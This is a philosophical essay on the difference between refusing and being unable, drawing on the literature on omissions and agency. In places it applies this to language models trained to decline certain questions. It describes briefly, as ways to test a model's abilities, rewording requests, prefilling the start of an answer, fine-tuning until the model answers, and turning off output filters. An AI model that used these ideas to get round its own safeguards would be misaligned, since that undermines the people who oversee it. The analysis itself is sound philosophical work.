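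This is why Luther's case looks so unlike a block. Someone prevented from complying by an obstacle would usually be glad to have it removed. A neighbour with a broken wrist, for example, might welcome an offer to carry the ladder for her. But there was no way to help Luther recant. A drug that made him say the words would have been an assault on him, because it would have removed what he was standing up for. His inability to bring himself to recant also made his refusal firm. If he could easily have recanted, he would still have been refusing, but his judges would have had more reason to keep asking.

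It is harder to say when a fixed will is the person's own. The mother in Frankfurt's example and Maggie in Wiens's both calmly decide to do something and then fail to do it. Frankfurt thinks the failure reveals what the mother really wants, while Wiens thinks Maggie's failure shows that she is unable to do it. Wiens considers the suggestion that Claudia's giving up reveals a "true preference" for doing something else. He replies that this follows only if choices always reveal preferences, which the economist Amartya Sen and others have disputed. What people do afterwards is probably better evidence. Maggie goes back to the table for years, so she does not seem to have accepted her fear, whereas a mother who keeps her child and is glad of it has accepted what stopped her.

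### Patients who "cannot will"

Unlike Luther with his conviction, a person with a phobia may see nothing in its favour. Someone with Lehrer's aversion to red sweets can believe that they are harmless and even that he would like the taste. Estlund gives the example of a glass bridge like the Grand Canyon Skywalk, four thousand feet above the river. Suppose a woman could save lives by crossing it but cannot bring herself to step onto it. Estlund thinks her fear might excuse her but would not cancel her duty. If she could cross only to save someone of her own race, however, we would stop believing that she was just afraid of heights. Changing what is at stake can therefore show whether an apparent phobia hides a preference.

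The English surgeon James Paget described patients who are harder to classify, with symptoms of paralysis or joint disease in a part of the body that was sound. In *Nervous Mimicry of Organic Diseases* (1874), he mentions a girl who had will enough "to rule the house" but not enough to walk a step, although her legs were as muscular as ever. Paget wrote that such patients say "I cannot", which looks like "I will not" but is "I cannot will". He wanted doctors to stop calling them hysterical, because many people took the word to mean that a patient was shamming or could get well if she pleased. He also warned against treating all illnesses of this kind as mental errors.

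Stone (2026), in *Mark Hallett and the renaissance of functional neurological disorder*, traces the idea back to Benjamin Brodie, who wrote in 1837 that in such a paralysis the muscles are capable of obeying the will, but the will is not exercised. Neurologists now call this functional neurological disorder. In some patients, researchers have found that the electrical activity that builds up in the brain before a voluntary movement also appears before jerks that the patients experience as involuntary, so the machinery of voluntary movement seems to be intact. But this evidence is about unwanted movements, and it may not explain a leg that doesn't move when the patient wants it to.

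Paget's patient shows how much the conditional analysis depends on the meaning of "try". If trying is the act of will, the girl never tries, and since her muscles are sound she would walk if she did. She would then count as able, for the same unsatisfying reason as the man with the sweets. If trying is what people ordinarily do when they sincerely mean to walk, she may well be trying hard and failing, and then she is unable. The second reading fits better with Paget's view that she is not faking. It also distinguishes her from Bill, although both "cannot will". Bill can't will because he wants an easy life, but Paget does not suggest that the girl is getting anything she wants.

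The table sets these cases beside a language model trained never to answer a certain kind of question.

| Addressee and request | If they tried and did not give up | What stops them | Would they welcome help in overcoming it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with paralysed legs, asked to stand | He would fail | Damaged nerves | Yes | Blocked |
| A phobic, asked to take a red sweet | He would succeed | A fear he sees no point in | Probably | Disputed: able on the bare analysis, unable if phobias are an exception |
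| Bill, asked to stop dumping rubbish | He would succeed | A preference for the easy way | Perhaps, since he wishes he had more willpower | Refused |
| Luther, asked to recant | He would succeed | His convictions | No | Refused |
| A language model, asked a kind of question it was trained never to answer | It depends on what counts as trying | The effects of its training | It is unclear whether the question applies | Open |

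### What trying would be for a language model

An analysis close to Estlund's has appeared in machine learning research. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" (quotation marks in the original). The paper also distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it).

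Researchers who study how well models do mathematics can mostly avoid asking what trying is. They ask a model the same question many times and count the correct answers, although they disagree about how many are enough. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a generous standard, counting a question as within a model's range if the chance *p* of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. By the same standard, people can draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, since *p* is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%. Someone who draws 100 times, each time from a freshly shuffled full pack, has an 86% chance of getting it at least once.

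*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, closer to Estlund's "tend to succeed". A task is out of reach if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 failed attempts. The jack of hearts falls just below that threshold. A task counts as feasible only if its success rate is far enough above zero to exclude "lucky guesses".

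These methods assume that the model is trying on every attempt. Suppose researchers ask our model a forbidden question 128 times and it declines every time. A simple count of successes would put the question among the problems the model can't solve, but the same count would show that Luther was incapable of recanting. The researchers need an equivalent of trying that applies to models, and there are at least four candidates.

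Researchers could reword the question, since models sometimes answer a request they would otherwise decline if it is rephrased. But disguising the question is a bit like offering a red sweet in the dark to someone with a phobia of red sweets. If he takes it, we learn that his arm works, but not whether he can take a sweet that he knows is red.

They could also write the first few words of an answer themselves. If the model then reliably completes the answer correctly, only the beginning was missing. The conditional analysis allows this because it asks what would happen if the addressee tried, and doesn't require that the addressee would ever start unaided, as Joe never would. Lehrer's objection is as strong here as it was for the sweets, since the model may be unable to produce the beginning. Some models might also start an answer and then decline partway through, like the Bill who turns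 back halfway to the bin.

A third method is to train the model a little more, until it answers. If a few examples on one topic are enough to bring out correct answers on many others, the extra training probably uncovered an ability the model already had. But the training has taught it something new if the examples have to contain the answers. Wiens similarly distinguishes abilities people have now from "second-order" abilities, which they could acquire through a long series of steps. Retraining also changes the model's weights, so researchers might be learning about a slightly different model from the one they first questioned.

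The fourth candidate is closest to what trying means for people. Some models work on a task over many steps, check their results, and take another approach when the first one fails. We could call this trying without supposing that the model feels any effort. If a model persists with difficult chemistry problems but stops at once when it reaches a forbidden one that is no harder, inability is a poor explanation for its stopping. We would have good reason to expect the model to solve the forbidden problem if it tried, though the comparison wouldn't prove that it would.

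### Character, compulsion or a missing part

Even if the model is able to answer, its training might have given it something like Luther's convictions or a phobia. If it isn't able, training has left it more like the paralysed man. Different training methods probably have different results, and a single model could have all three kinds of obstacle.

If developers keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, and the model cannot work out an answer from what remains, the model has a missing part and a request for that answer is blocked. If anyone refused, it was the developers, before the request was made. Their position is something like Scheming Bill's, though their motives are usually better.

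A trained response would look more like a phobia or compulsion if superficial features of a request triggered it. Lehrer imagines a person with a phobia who avoids sweets because they look like blood. Similarly, a model might decline a harmless question about how to kill a computer process because it contains the word "kill". The response would also look like a compulsion if the model declined to answer after concluding in its written reasoning that it should. That would resemble Claudia's trouble more than Tal's, at least if the written reasoning reflects what produced the output fairly accurately.

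The case for character would be stronger if the model's refusals matched the rest of its conduct and extended sensibly to situations that its training had not covered. The case doesn't fail just because somebody else put the tendency there. Luther's convictions also owed something to his parents, teachers and monastery, and Frankfurt's distinction depends on a person's attitude towards a motive, whatever its origin. A model's attitude towards its refusals is hard to establish, because the training that produced the refusals could also have produced any sentence endorsing them. Luther's words were better evidence of his attitude because he risked his life by saying them.

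The model seems to meet Southwood's condition, since it could have done little or nothing to change how training shaped it. That may be a reason not to blame the model, but doesn't settle whether it was able to answer, or whether it declined for a reason of its own.

Rewording a request can help to distinguish a phobia from a conviction, as long as the new wording is as plain as the old. If someone had tricked Luther into signing a recantation in a language he couldn't read, we would have learned nothing about his convictions. But if he had refused when asked in Latin and then recanted when asked in German, we would have to conclude that he had been objecting to the Latin.

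## Not acting as something one does

Someone who could comply with a request but doesn't has not necessarily refused it. A neighbour who was due to return a borrowed ladder on Saturday and didn't may have decided to keep it, or she may have forgotten. She could have spent the day in her garden in either case. If she decided to keep the ladder, not returning it seems to be something she did, and we can ask her why. But it is hard to say what she did, because the complaint is that something did not happen.

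The difficulty comes from a widely held theory that an action is an event with the right kind of cause. In *Negative Agency*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke gives the example of typing a sentence. His fingers move, and the movements count as an action because of what caused them. When he refrains from typing, there are no such movements. We could say that his intention caused their absence, but an absence seems a very different kind of thing from a movement, if it is a thing at all. Results raise the same problem. If he leaves his office without turning out the lights, the wasted electricity seems to result from an action that never took place.

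In *The Problem of Negative Action*, Payton (2021) describes this as a conflict between three claims that all look true: refraining is a genuine action, actions are events, and some cases of refraining are absences of events. Clarke rejects the first claim for many cases, and Payton rejects the third.

### Forbearing, forgetting and dithering

An older definition, which doesn't mention events, comes from the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he says that a person forbears to do something on a given occasion if, and only if, they can do it but do not. This excludes things a person can't do, such as changing the weather or opening a window that is already open.

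Von Wright also distinguishes forbearing from preventing. If p stands for "the door is open", he writes the change from closed to open as ¬pTp. Opening the door is d(¬pTp), and forbearing to open it is f(¬pTp). Holding it shut against a spring is d(¬pT¬p), which he calls suppression. Suppression is itself an act, and it is possible only if the door would otherwise open.

The definition is too weak to capture refusal because it leaves out what the person knows and wants. Under it, the neighbour who forgot the ladder forbore to return it. Von Wright even says that someone who tries and fails to do a thing within their ability has forborne to do it, so a language model that usually adds correctly but makes a slip has forborne to give the right total. He accepts that the word could be defined differently and lists three stronger senses. In the first, the person knows that they can do the thing.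 In the second, they also decide to leave it undone. In the third, they also feel tempted to do it, which is what we usually mean by "abstain".

Knowing that one could act, without deciding whether to, is not enough for an intentional omission. Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, imagines a man in a rocking chair on his porch who sees a car accident in the street. He knows he could help, but he doesn't want to disturb himself, so he keeps rocking. He has intentionally omitted to help. Suppose instead that he can't make up his mind, and is aware all the while that he could be helping and isn't. Some definitions of refraining require only ability and awareness, so under them this man also refrains from helping. Zimmerman replies that he is merely vacillating.

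Zimmerman therefore requires that the person intend not to do the thing and intentionally do something else instead, even if only staying in the chair. The man on the porch didn't fetch a drink of water either, but that omission was unintentional unless he meant not to fetch one. A person can also intentionally omit something he wants to do. If the man's daughter had been kidnapped and he was waiting by the telephone for news, he might badly want to help the victims and still intentionally stay where he was. By this test, a neighbour who is still wondering on Sunday whether to return the ladder has not yet refused.

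### Whether refraining is an event

Refraining is sometimes plainly an action. Clarke describes a mime who stands frozen in mid-gesture for many minutes, constantly adjusting the tension in her muscles. She refrains from moving by holding the pose, so her refraining is probably just the act of holding it, described in terms of what she isn't doing.

The philosopher Michael Smith treats all refraining this way. If a woman decides not to take a chocolate, he says, she has to keep her arm somewhere other than on its way to the box, and its position is under her control. Clarke answers that her arms may already have been hanging at her sides. Gravity keeps them there, just as it keeps the chocolates in the box. She could move her arms or the chocolates, so the position of both is under her control, but she isn't doing anything to keep either in place. Her refraining can't be the decision itself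 either, since she might decide against a chocolate, get distracted, and take one anyway.

Clarke concludes that the woman refrains even though there may be nothing in the world that is her refraining. He offers five conditions that are jointly sufficient:

- She has the ability and opportunity to take a chocolate.
- She believes she can.
- She intends not to, both just before and at the time.
- This intention prevents her from taking one without undermining her control.
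- She is aware that she isn't taking one.

For example, the intention prevents her from taking a chocolate if she was deliberating and would have ended up taking one had she not formed the intention. The phrase about control rules out freak cases, such as an intention that sets off an attack of narcolepsy.

Clarke does not think every case of refraining meets these conditions. A man can intentionally miss a conference without thinking about it on the day, if he decided months ago not to book the trip. Clarke has refrained from smoking for twenty years, though he was asleep for much of that time and is no longer tempted. He finds it implausible that his refraining is some single thing spread over two decades.

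A comparison in Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* raises a problem for his view. One weapon goes off if someone presses a lever, and another goes off if that person fails to press it. The failure predicts and explains the second explosion as well as the press does the first, and the person is equally to blame. If there is no such thing as the failure, it is odd that it explains so much. In *Mere Manifestations of Agency?*, Payton objects instead that it is hard to draw a line between actions and things that only manifest our agency.

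Payton's own solution, in *Realizer-Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Events*, is that refraining is an ordinary event that plays an "ensuring" role. If the neighbour drives to her sister's on Saturday with the ladder on the roof of her car, the drive ensures that she doesn't return it, so the drive is her refraining. Kenneth Silver also argues that omissions are events and actions. Treating omissions as events makes the role of intention easy to explain, because an intention can cause the drive as it causes any other action. But ensuring doesn't require an intention. If she forgets the ladder is there and drives off, the drive still ensures that she doesn't return it, so an event theory has to add an intention to distinguish refraining from forgetting.

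Event theories also have trouble saying which event an omission is. Bernstein imagines a gardener who had a week to water a plant, which would have taken ten minutes, and never did. No particular ten minutes was his failure to water it, and if we count everything that happened that week, the failure becomes absurdly large. An event theory must also avoid giving omissions too many effects. The plant would have survived if the Queen of England had watered it, but few people would say she killed it. Clarke gives the example of a doctor who is dining in a restaurant when she should be giving a patient a life-saving injection. If she had not been dining, she would have been dancing, so the patient's death does not depend on the dinner.

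Most of these examples are about neglect, and they are weaker objections when someone intends not to comply. A person who turns down a request usually says so, and a person who keeps quiet on purpose has often done something to ensure the result. Still, the working definition of refusal depends on whether the neighbour had her own reason for keeping the ladder, not on whether an event occurred, and she could have such a reason while lying still on the sofa. Clarke's account is enough for this purpose, even if Payton is right that there is more to find.

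### Resisting an action

Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, agrees with Clarke that intentional omissions are not standard actions, but she classes them as activities, which go on over time like running, rather than performances, which someone completes, like closing a window. This fits the ex-smoker, since nobody could count how many times he has not smoked. It also allows that keeping up an omission can take work.

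Kärki's condition for an intentional omission is "procedural metacognition" about the action not done, which means roughly that the person monitors and regulates their tendency to do it. This fits someone on a diet sitting next to a cake, but it fits Clarke's other cases less well. The man who decided months ago to skip the conference has nothing to regulate on the day, and neither does a sleeping ex-smoker.

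Kärki is especially interested in omissions that resist something, such as strikes, boycotts and deliberate non-voting. People may resist the action itself or something it represents. For example, a boycotter may love the coffee but object to the company that sells it. Outside observers easily mistake intentional omissions for passivity, so Kärki recommends listening to the people concerned. She also suggests that beliefs and desires, the usual explanation of behaviour, may not fully account for this kind of resistance. But a refusal need not be resistance. Someone who turns down a party invitation because they would rather read is not resisting the party or its host.

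The philosopher Myles Brand defined refraining from an action as not doing it, while doing something else to prevent oneself from doing it. This covers a person who puts their hands in their pockets to keep them off the chocolates. In *Omissions and Other Negative Actions*, Walton objects with the case of Cass, who has her jaws wired shut to lose weight. Two weeks later she sees a chocolate cake and tries to gorge herself on it. She acted to prevent herself from eating, and it worked, but it would be wrong to say that she is refraining from eating the cake, because she is willing to eat it and the wires stop her.

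### Glad to stay in a locked room

John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), describes a man who is carried asleep into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and locked in. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but is not free, because he could not leave if he chose to. Locke says the same of a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move.

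The man is both blocked from leaving and unwilling to leave, and he doesn't know about the block. His ignorance matters on Locke's later view that willing means exerting a power one believes one has. If he had tried the handle and found the door locked, he might still be glad to be there, but he could no longer decide to stay.

Some commentators doubt that the will of the man in Locke's locked room explains his staying, since the lock would have kept him there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* replies that an outcome can have two causes, here his will and the lock. We might also question whether the lock helped cause his staying, since nobody tried the door.

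Whether Locke's man refrains from leaving depends on the account. Locke calls his staying a forbearance, but on the encyclopedia's reading that only means that he doesn't leave. Zimmerman answers with a variation on the man on the porch, in which someone has secured the man to his chair without his knowledge. Zimmerman says this man omits to try to help but does not omit to help, because he couldn't have helped.

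Von Wright makes a similar point about a swimmer on the bank of a river that is too wide for him. By staying out of the water, the swimmer forbears to try to cross, but he doesn't forbear to cross. The locked room is harder for von Wright, because he recognises that "can" may mean either a general ability, which a person keeps from one occasion to the next, or success on a particular occasion. A lock removes only the second. The man still knows how to leave a room, so he forbears to leave if "can" means general ability, but not if it means success that evening.

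Locke's man does not meet all of Clarke's five conditions. He has no opportunity to leave, and his intention to stay doesn't prevent him from leaving, because he could not have got through the door however much he deliberated. But Clarke offers the conditions only as sufficient, so the man may still be refraining from leaving. On Payton's account, his sitting and talking is presumably his refraining, provided that it can ensure he stays even though the door would have kept him there anyway. On Kärki's account, the question is whether he was keeping an inclination to leave in check, and he seems to have none.

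Zimmerman's answer is the most useful for requests because it distinguishes what a person refused from what they could not have done anyway. If a friend calls to ask the man to come home and he says he would rather stay, he has refused to try, although he could not have come home even if he had agreed.

### Sharks, and a man called Black

Suppose the friend has cooked dinner for him. It isn't obvious that we can blame him for missing it, since he could not have got there. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that being unable to do otherwise does not always excuse a person. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones do it, for instance by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible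 as he would have been if Black had not been there.

An example by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, known as "Sharks", supports the opposite conclusion. A man walking on a beach sees a child drowning. He believes he could easily save the child, but decides not to bother and walks on. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is surely to blame for not trying, but Fischer and Ravizza hold that he is not responsible for failing to save the child.

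*Responsibility and Control* (1998) explains the difference by looking at what actually led to the outcome and ignoring interventions that never started. Without Black's intervention, a different decision by Jones would have led to a different result. But the sharks were already in the water, so a different decision by the man on the beach would not have saved the child.

Locke's lock works like the sharks. It was in place all evening and would have made any attempt to leave fail, so the man is responsible for not trying to leave but not for missing dinner. If we replace the lock with Black, who would make him decide to stay if he began to waver, then he is responsible for missing dinner too. Zimmerman suspects that people may be responsible in this way for not doing something even when not doing it doesn't count as an omission. If so, we can't settle whether someone refrained by asking whether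 they were to blame.

### A model behind a filter

A filter that removes a language model's harmful answers can also keep the model's effort from producing its result. The model may or may not be disposed to decline, and the filter may or may not be set to stop the answer, which gives four cases.

| | The filter would let an answer through | The filter would stop an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model would decline** | The model declines, and nothing else stands in the way | The model declines, and the filter has nothing to remove |
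| **The model would answer** | The user gets the answer | The model writes the answer, and the filter removes it |

The model in the top right-hand cell is in the position of Locke's man. In von Wright's terms, a filter suppresses answers, and it can suppress only those that would otherwise appear. In both cells of the top row, the user sees the same sentence declining the request.

The model complies in the bottom left-hand cell, so there is nothing to classify. For the other three cells, I assume for comparison that a trained tendency to decline can play the same role as an intention. The next table shows whether the model refrains from giving the user the answer.

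| Account | Declines, filter would let an answer through | Declines, filter would stop an answer | Answers, filter removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wright's basic definition, "can" as general ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Von Wright's basic definition, "can" as success on the occasion | Yes | No | No |
| Zimmerman | Yes | No, but it omits to try | No |
| Clarke | Yes, if the tendency is what prevented an answer | Left open | No |
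| Payton | Yes, by writing the text that declines | Probably yes | No |
| Kärki | Only if it monitors and regulates a tendency to answer | Only if it monitors and regulates a tendency to answer | No |

Even if omissions are events, as Silver claims, we would still need to know whether omitting something requires the ability to do it before we could decide the middle column.

Von Wright's basic definition gives the same result in the last two columns whichever way we read "can", so it doesn't distinguish a model that was unwilling from one that did its best and was blocked. His stronger sense does, because it requires a decision to leave the thing undone. We can also distinguish the two models by asking about the smaller task of writing an answer. The filter stops an answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't stop the model from writing one. On Zimmerman's account, the model that declines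 has omitted to write an answer, whether or not the filter would have blocked that answer.

On the working definition, the top right-hand cell contains a refusal to write the answer, even though the request to receive it was blocked anyway. This matters to someone who is thinking of switching off the filter, because doing so would get them the answer in the bottom row but not in the top one.

A safety device would be more like Black if it monitored a model's internal activity and pushed the model towards declining whenever it was about to comply. If the model declines without a push, the device's presence is no reason to deny that the model refused. If the device pushes, the model still writes a sentence declining the request, but it does so because of the device.

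All of this assumes that the request reaches the model. Some filters check requests before the model receives them, and if a filter blocks a request, the model has nothing to decline. We may be able to predict that the model would have declined, but that is only a fact about its tendencies. Similarly, a neighbour hasn't refused a request that was sent to her old number, even if she would have said no.

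## Testing whether an obstacle is an agent

Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never go round it. The American psychologist William James contrasted them with Romeo, who moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in the way. If there is a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way to reach her. James argued that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed goal and can keep changing his path.

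James thought that pursuing an end and choosing the means to it was the mark of a mind. Physiologists of his time applied a similar test to frogs. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Some physiologists concluded that even a frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose.

Someone whose request has failed can apply James's test to the obstacle by changing something and seeing whether the obstacle responds, and what it responds to. The wall stays where it is while Romeo climbs it, but Juliet's relatives would have come after him if they had seen him.

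### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies for predicting what a chess computer will do. We take the physical stance when we work out its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we assume that every part works as designed and follow the program's instructions. We take the intentional stance when we treat the computer as having information and goals, and expect it to make the best move it can. The best chess programs in 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. Dennett adds that people mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, for example that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

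These stances suggest a rule for failed requests. If physics or design explains the failure, the request was blocked, usually by a breakdown. If the best way to predict the failure is from beliefs and desires, it is a candidate for a refusal. (A design explanation doesn't always mean that something is broken. A time lock that keeps a bank manager out of the vault at midnight is working perfectly.)

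The rule needs a safeguard, because almost anything can be said to want what it does. The intentional stance has to predict something that we could not have predicted as easily without it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a lectern described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Saying that a stuck gate wants to stay shut is equally uninformative. Dennett argues that people are free to take whichever stance they like, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. The impression that a crashed computer is being stubborn usually fails this test, because it doesn't help anyone predict what would make the computer cooperate.

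### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of description. A device is a rule that uses the history of a system's inputs and outputs to give the probability of each possible next output. An agent has a goal, expressed as a utility function that scores outcomes, and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. With probability ε it takes some other action, which allows for mistakes.

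Each kind of description covers many particular devices or goals, which Orseau and colleagues combine into a weighted average. Suppose the devices together give the observed behaviour a probability D, and the agents give it a probability A. If the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead, which still allowed about 10^14 different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach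 a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the route was hard to find and a simple reactive rule was unlikely to produce it. Random movement fitted neither description well, but came out as 92% likely to be a device.

In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. The triangle looked more like a device when the calculation assumed that agents keep one goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like an agent once it allowed occasional changes of goal. Similarly, when a person changes their mind about a request, an observer who hasn't allowed for this might take them for a faulty mechanism.

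A system can count as an agent even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well by responding to the current position, without searching ahead. We would need a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers to describe it as a device, but only a few words to say that it wants to win at Go.

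### A gate that may have a keeper

We can work through the same rule by hand for a traveller who comes to a closed gate. Either the gate is stuck and opens 5% of the time whatever the traveller says, or a keeper behind it decides whether to open it. The keeper opens it 80% of the time if the traveller gives a good reason and 5% of the time otherwise. The traveller starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a keeper.

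Suppose the traveller asks three times without giving a reason, and the gate stays shut each time. The probability of this is 0.95³, or about 86%, whether the gate is stuck or has a keeper. The chance of a keeper therefore stays at 10%, and would stay there even after three hundred such failures.

Next the traveller gives two good reasons, and the gate opens after each one. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of this result gives 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for a keeper and 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225 for a stuck gate. The probability of a keeper is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.00225), or about 97%. If both reasons fail instead, the figures are 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 and 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.812, and the probability falls to about 0.5%.

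| What the traveller tries | Result | Probability of a keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Three requests without a reason | All fail | 10% |
| One good reason | It works | 64% |
| Two good reasons | Both work | 97% |
| Two good reasons | One works and one fails | 27% |
| Two good reasons | Both fail | 0.5% |

A success is stronger evidence than a failure here. A gate with a keeper is 16 times as likely as a stuck gate to open for a good reason, so a success multiplies the odds of a keeper by 16, while a failure divides them by only 4.75. The three earlier failures were not evidence either way when they happened, but once the gate has opened for two good reasons, the traveller should think they were probably a keeper's refusals to open it without a reason.

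The traveller changes only the reasons, so the test can show whether the obstacle responds to them. A long record of failures can't show this if the reasons were the same every time.

### A lock that listens for a word

The example so far leaves out a third possibility. The gate might have an automatic lock that opens 80% of the time when its microphone picks up the word "doctor", and 5% of the time otherwise. If the traveller said "My friend needs a doctor" and then "I'm the doctor you sent for", the lock would respond exactly as the keeper would.

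Suppose the traveller had initially given this lock a 10% chance, the keeper 10% and a stuck gate 80%. After the two successes, the keeper and the lock are equally likely, at about 49% each, so the earlier figure of 97% was far too high. The traveller can tell them apart by rewording the first reason: "My friend is bleeding badly, and the hospital is on your side." The keeper still has an 80% chance of opening, but the lock's chance drops to 5%.

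| Evidence so far | Keeper | Word lock | Stuck gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasons containing "doctor" both work | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| The reworded reason then works too | 93.9% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| The reworded reason fails instead | 17.0% | 80.5% | 2.5% |

The traveller can also use the word without giving the reason, for example by saying "Nobody here needs a doctor." If the gate opened for the reworded reason but stays shut for this, the probability of a keeper rises to about 98.5%. The robot that walked off the edge after a person promised to catch it had passed only the equivalent of the traveller's first test. Both a keeper and a word lock would pass that test, although we could read the robot's program to find out which it resembles. Wording alone measurably affects whether AI services decline a request, so the word-lock explanation matters for them too.

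A locksmith could defeat the reworded test by adding "bleeding" and "hospital" to the list of words. The traveller could try again with "She has been stabbed", the locksmith could add "stabbed", and so on. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains why the traveller wins this exchange. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus explains everything it does, so we don't need to mention what it wants or thinks. Another animal gets food in many different ways and in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing these episodes have in common is that the animal could get food by doing something, and did it. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite episodes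 that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

By this condition, a gate that opens for one word gives us no grounds for talking about reasons. But if it opens for hundreds of sentences that have nothing in common except that each gives a good reason to open it, we need the idea of a good reason to describe what it does. Orseau and colleagues offer a way to penalize the locksmith's list for its length. In one version of their method, each device starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Picking one word from a dictionary of 8,192 takes 13 bits, so each word added to the list divides the lock's starting weight by 8,192.

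Dennett makes a related point with Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict each motion of his fingers as he dials. They have still missed a real pattern unless they see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Similarly, a traveller who had memorised every sentence that ever persuaded a keeper would still not know what to say next, although memorising the word list would be enough to understand the lock.

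### Changing what an action leads to

Another test is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if their actions had different effects. It contrasts a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper criticises Orseau's method for considering only what a system actually does, which could result in such a rock being classed as an agent.

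Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction on a quarter of its moves. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. If it finds this out and wants the cheese, it should head left to end up on the right. As a further check, they cut the connection between the mouse's movement and its effects. An agent's policy should then stop responding to where the cheese is, because nothing it does makes a difference.

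Kenton and colleagues apply the definition of an agent to a thermostat by imagining that somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. An existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. The same goes for many programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the program's behaviour. The policy is usually frozen after training and won't adapt, so they count the training process as the agent.

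Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but a user can tell a model that circumstances have changed, just as one would tell a person. If the model then answers differently because its answer would now have different effects, its fixed weights are no reason to deny that it has adapted.

### Thermostats and other false alarms

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent. Dennett allows it a handful of beliefs and desires, but considers it about the most minimal case worth discussing. Orseau and colleagues treat it as borderline, because a rule ("start heating if it is too cold") describes its behavior about as simply as a goal does ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). Bennett says it is not an agent, because it always responds to the same kind of input in the same way.

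Dennett thinks the case would change if we gave the thermostat more connections to the world. It might have an eye that recognises people shivering, or enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and it might buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank if we attached it to different equipment. But the more of these abilities we added, the harder it would be to use the device for anything except keeping rooms warm, and the better our grounds would be for saying that its internal states are about heat.

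A system can pass Kenton's test with much less than this. An engineer could program a thermostat to check whether the room gets warmer when it switches the equipment on, and to reverse its rule if the room gets colder. That thermostat would adapt if its heater were replaced with a cooler, without any help from its designers. But it would do nothing if someone asked for more heat because their grandmother was ill, since it responds to temperature and not to reasons for granting a request. So a test for refusal has to check whether the system responds to reasons that bear on the request.

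An adaptive lock might pass even that test. Suppose it records what visitors say and learns from its owner's reactions which of them it should have let in. After enough practice, it might open for a new reason in new words, and stay shut when a sentence contains the word "doctor" but gives no reason. The traveller would be right to keep offering reasons, since they work. But it isn't obvious that passing these tests is enough for the lock's staying shut to count as a choice.

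### Choosing the goal and drawing the boundary

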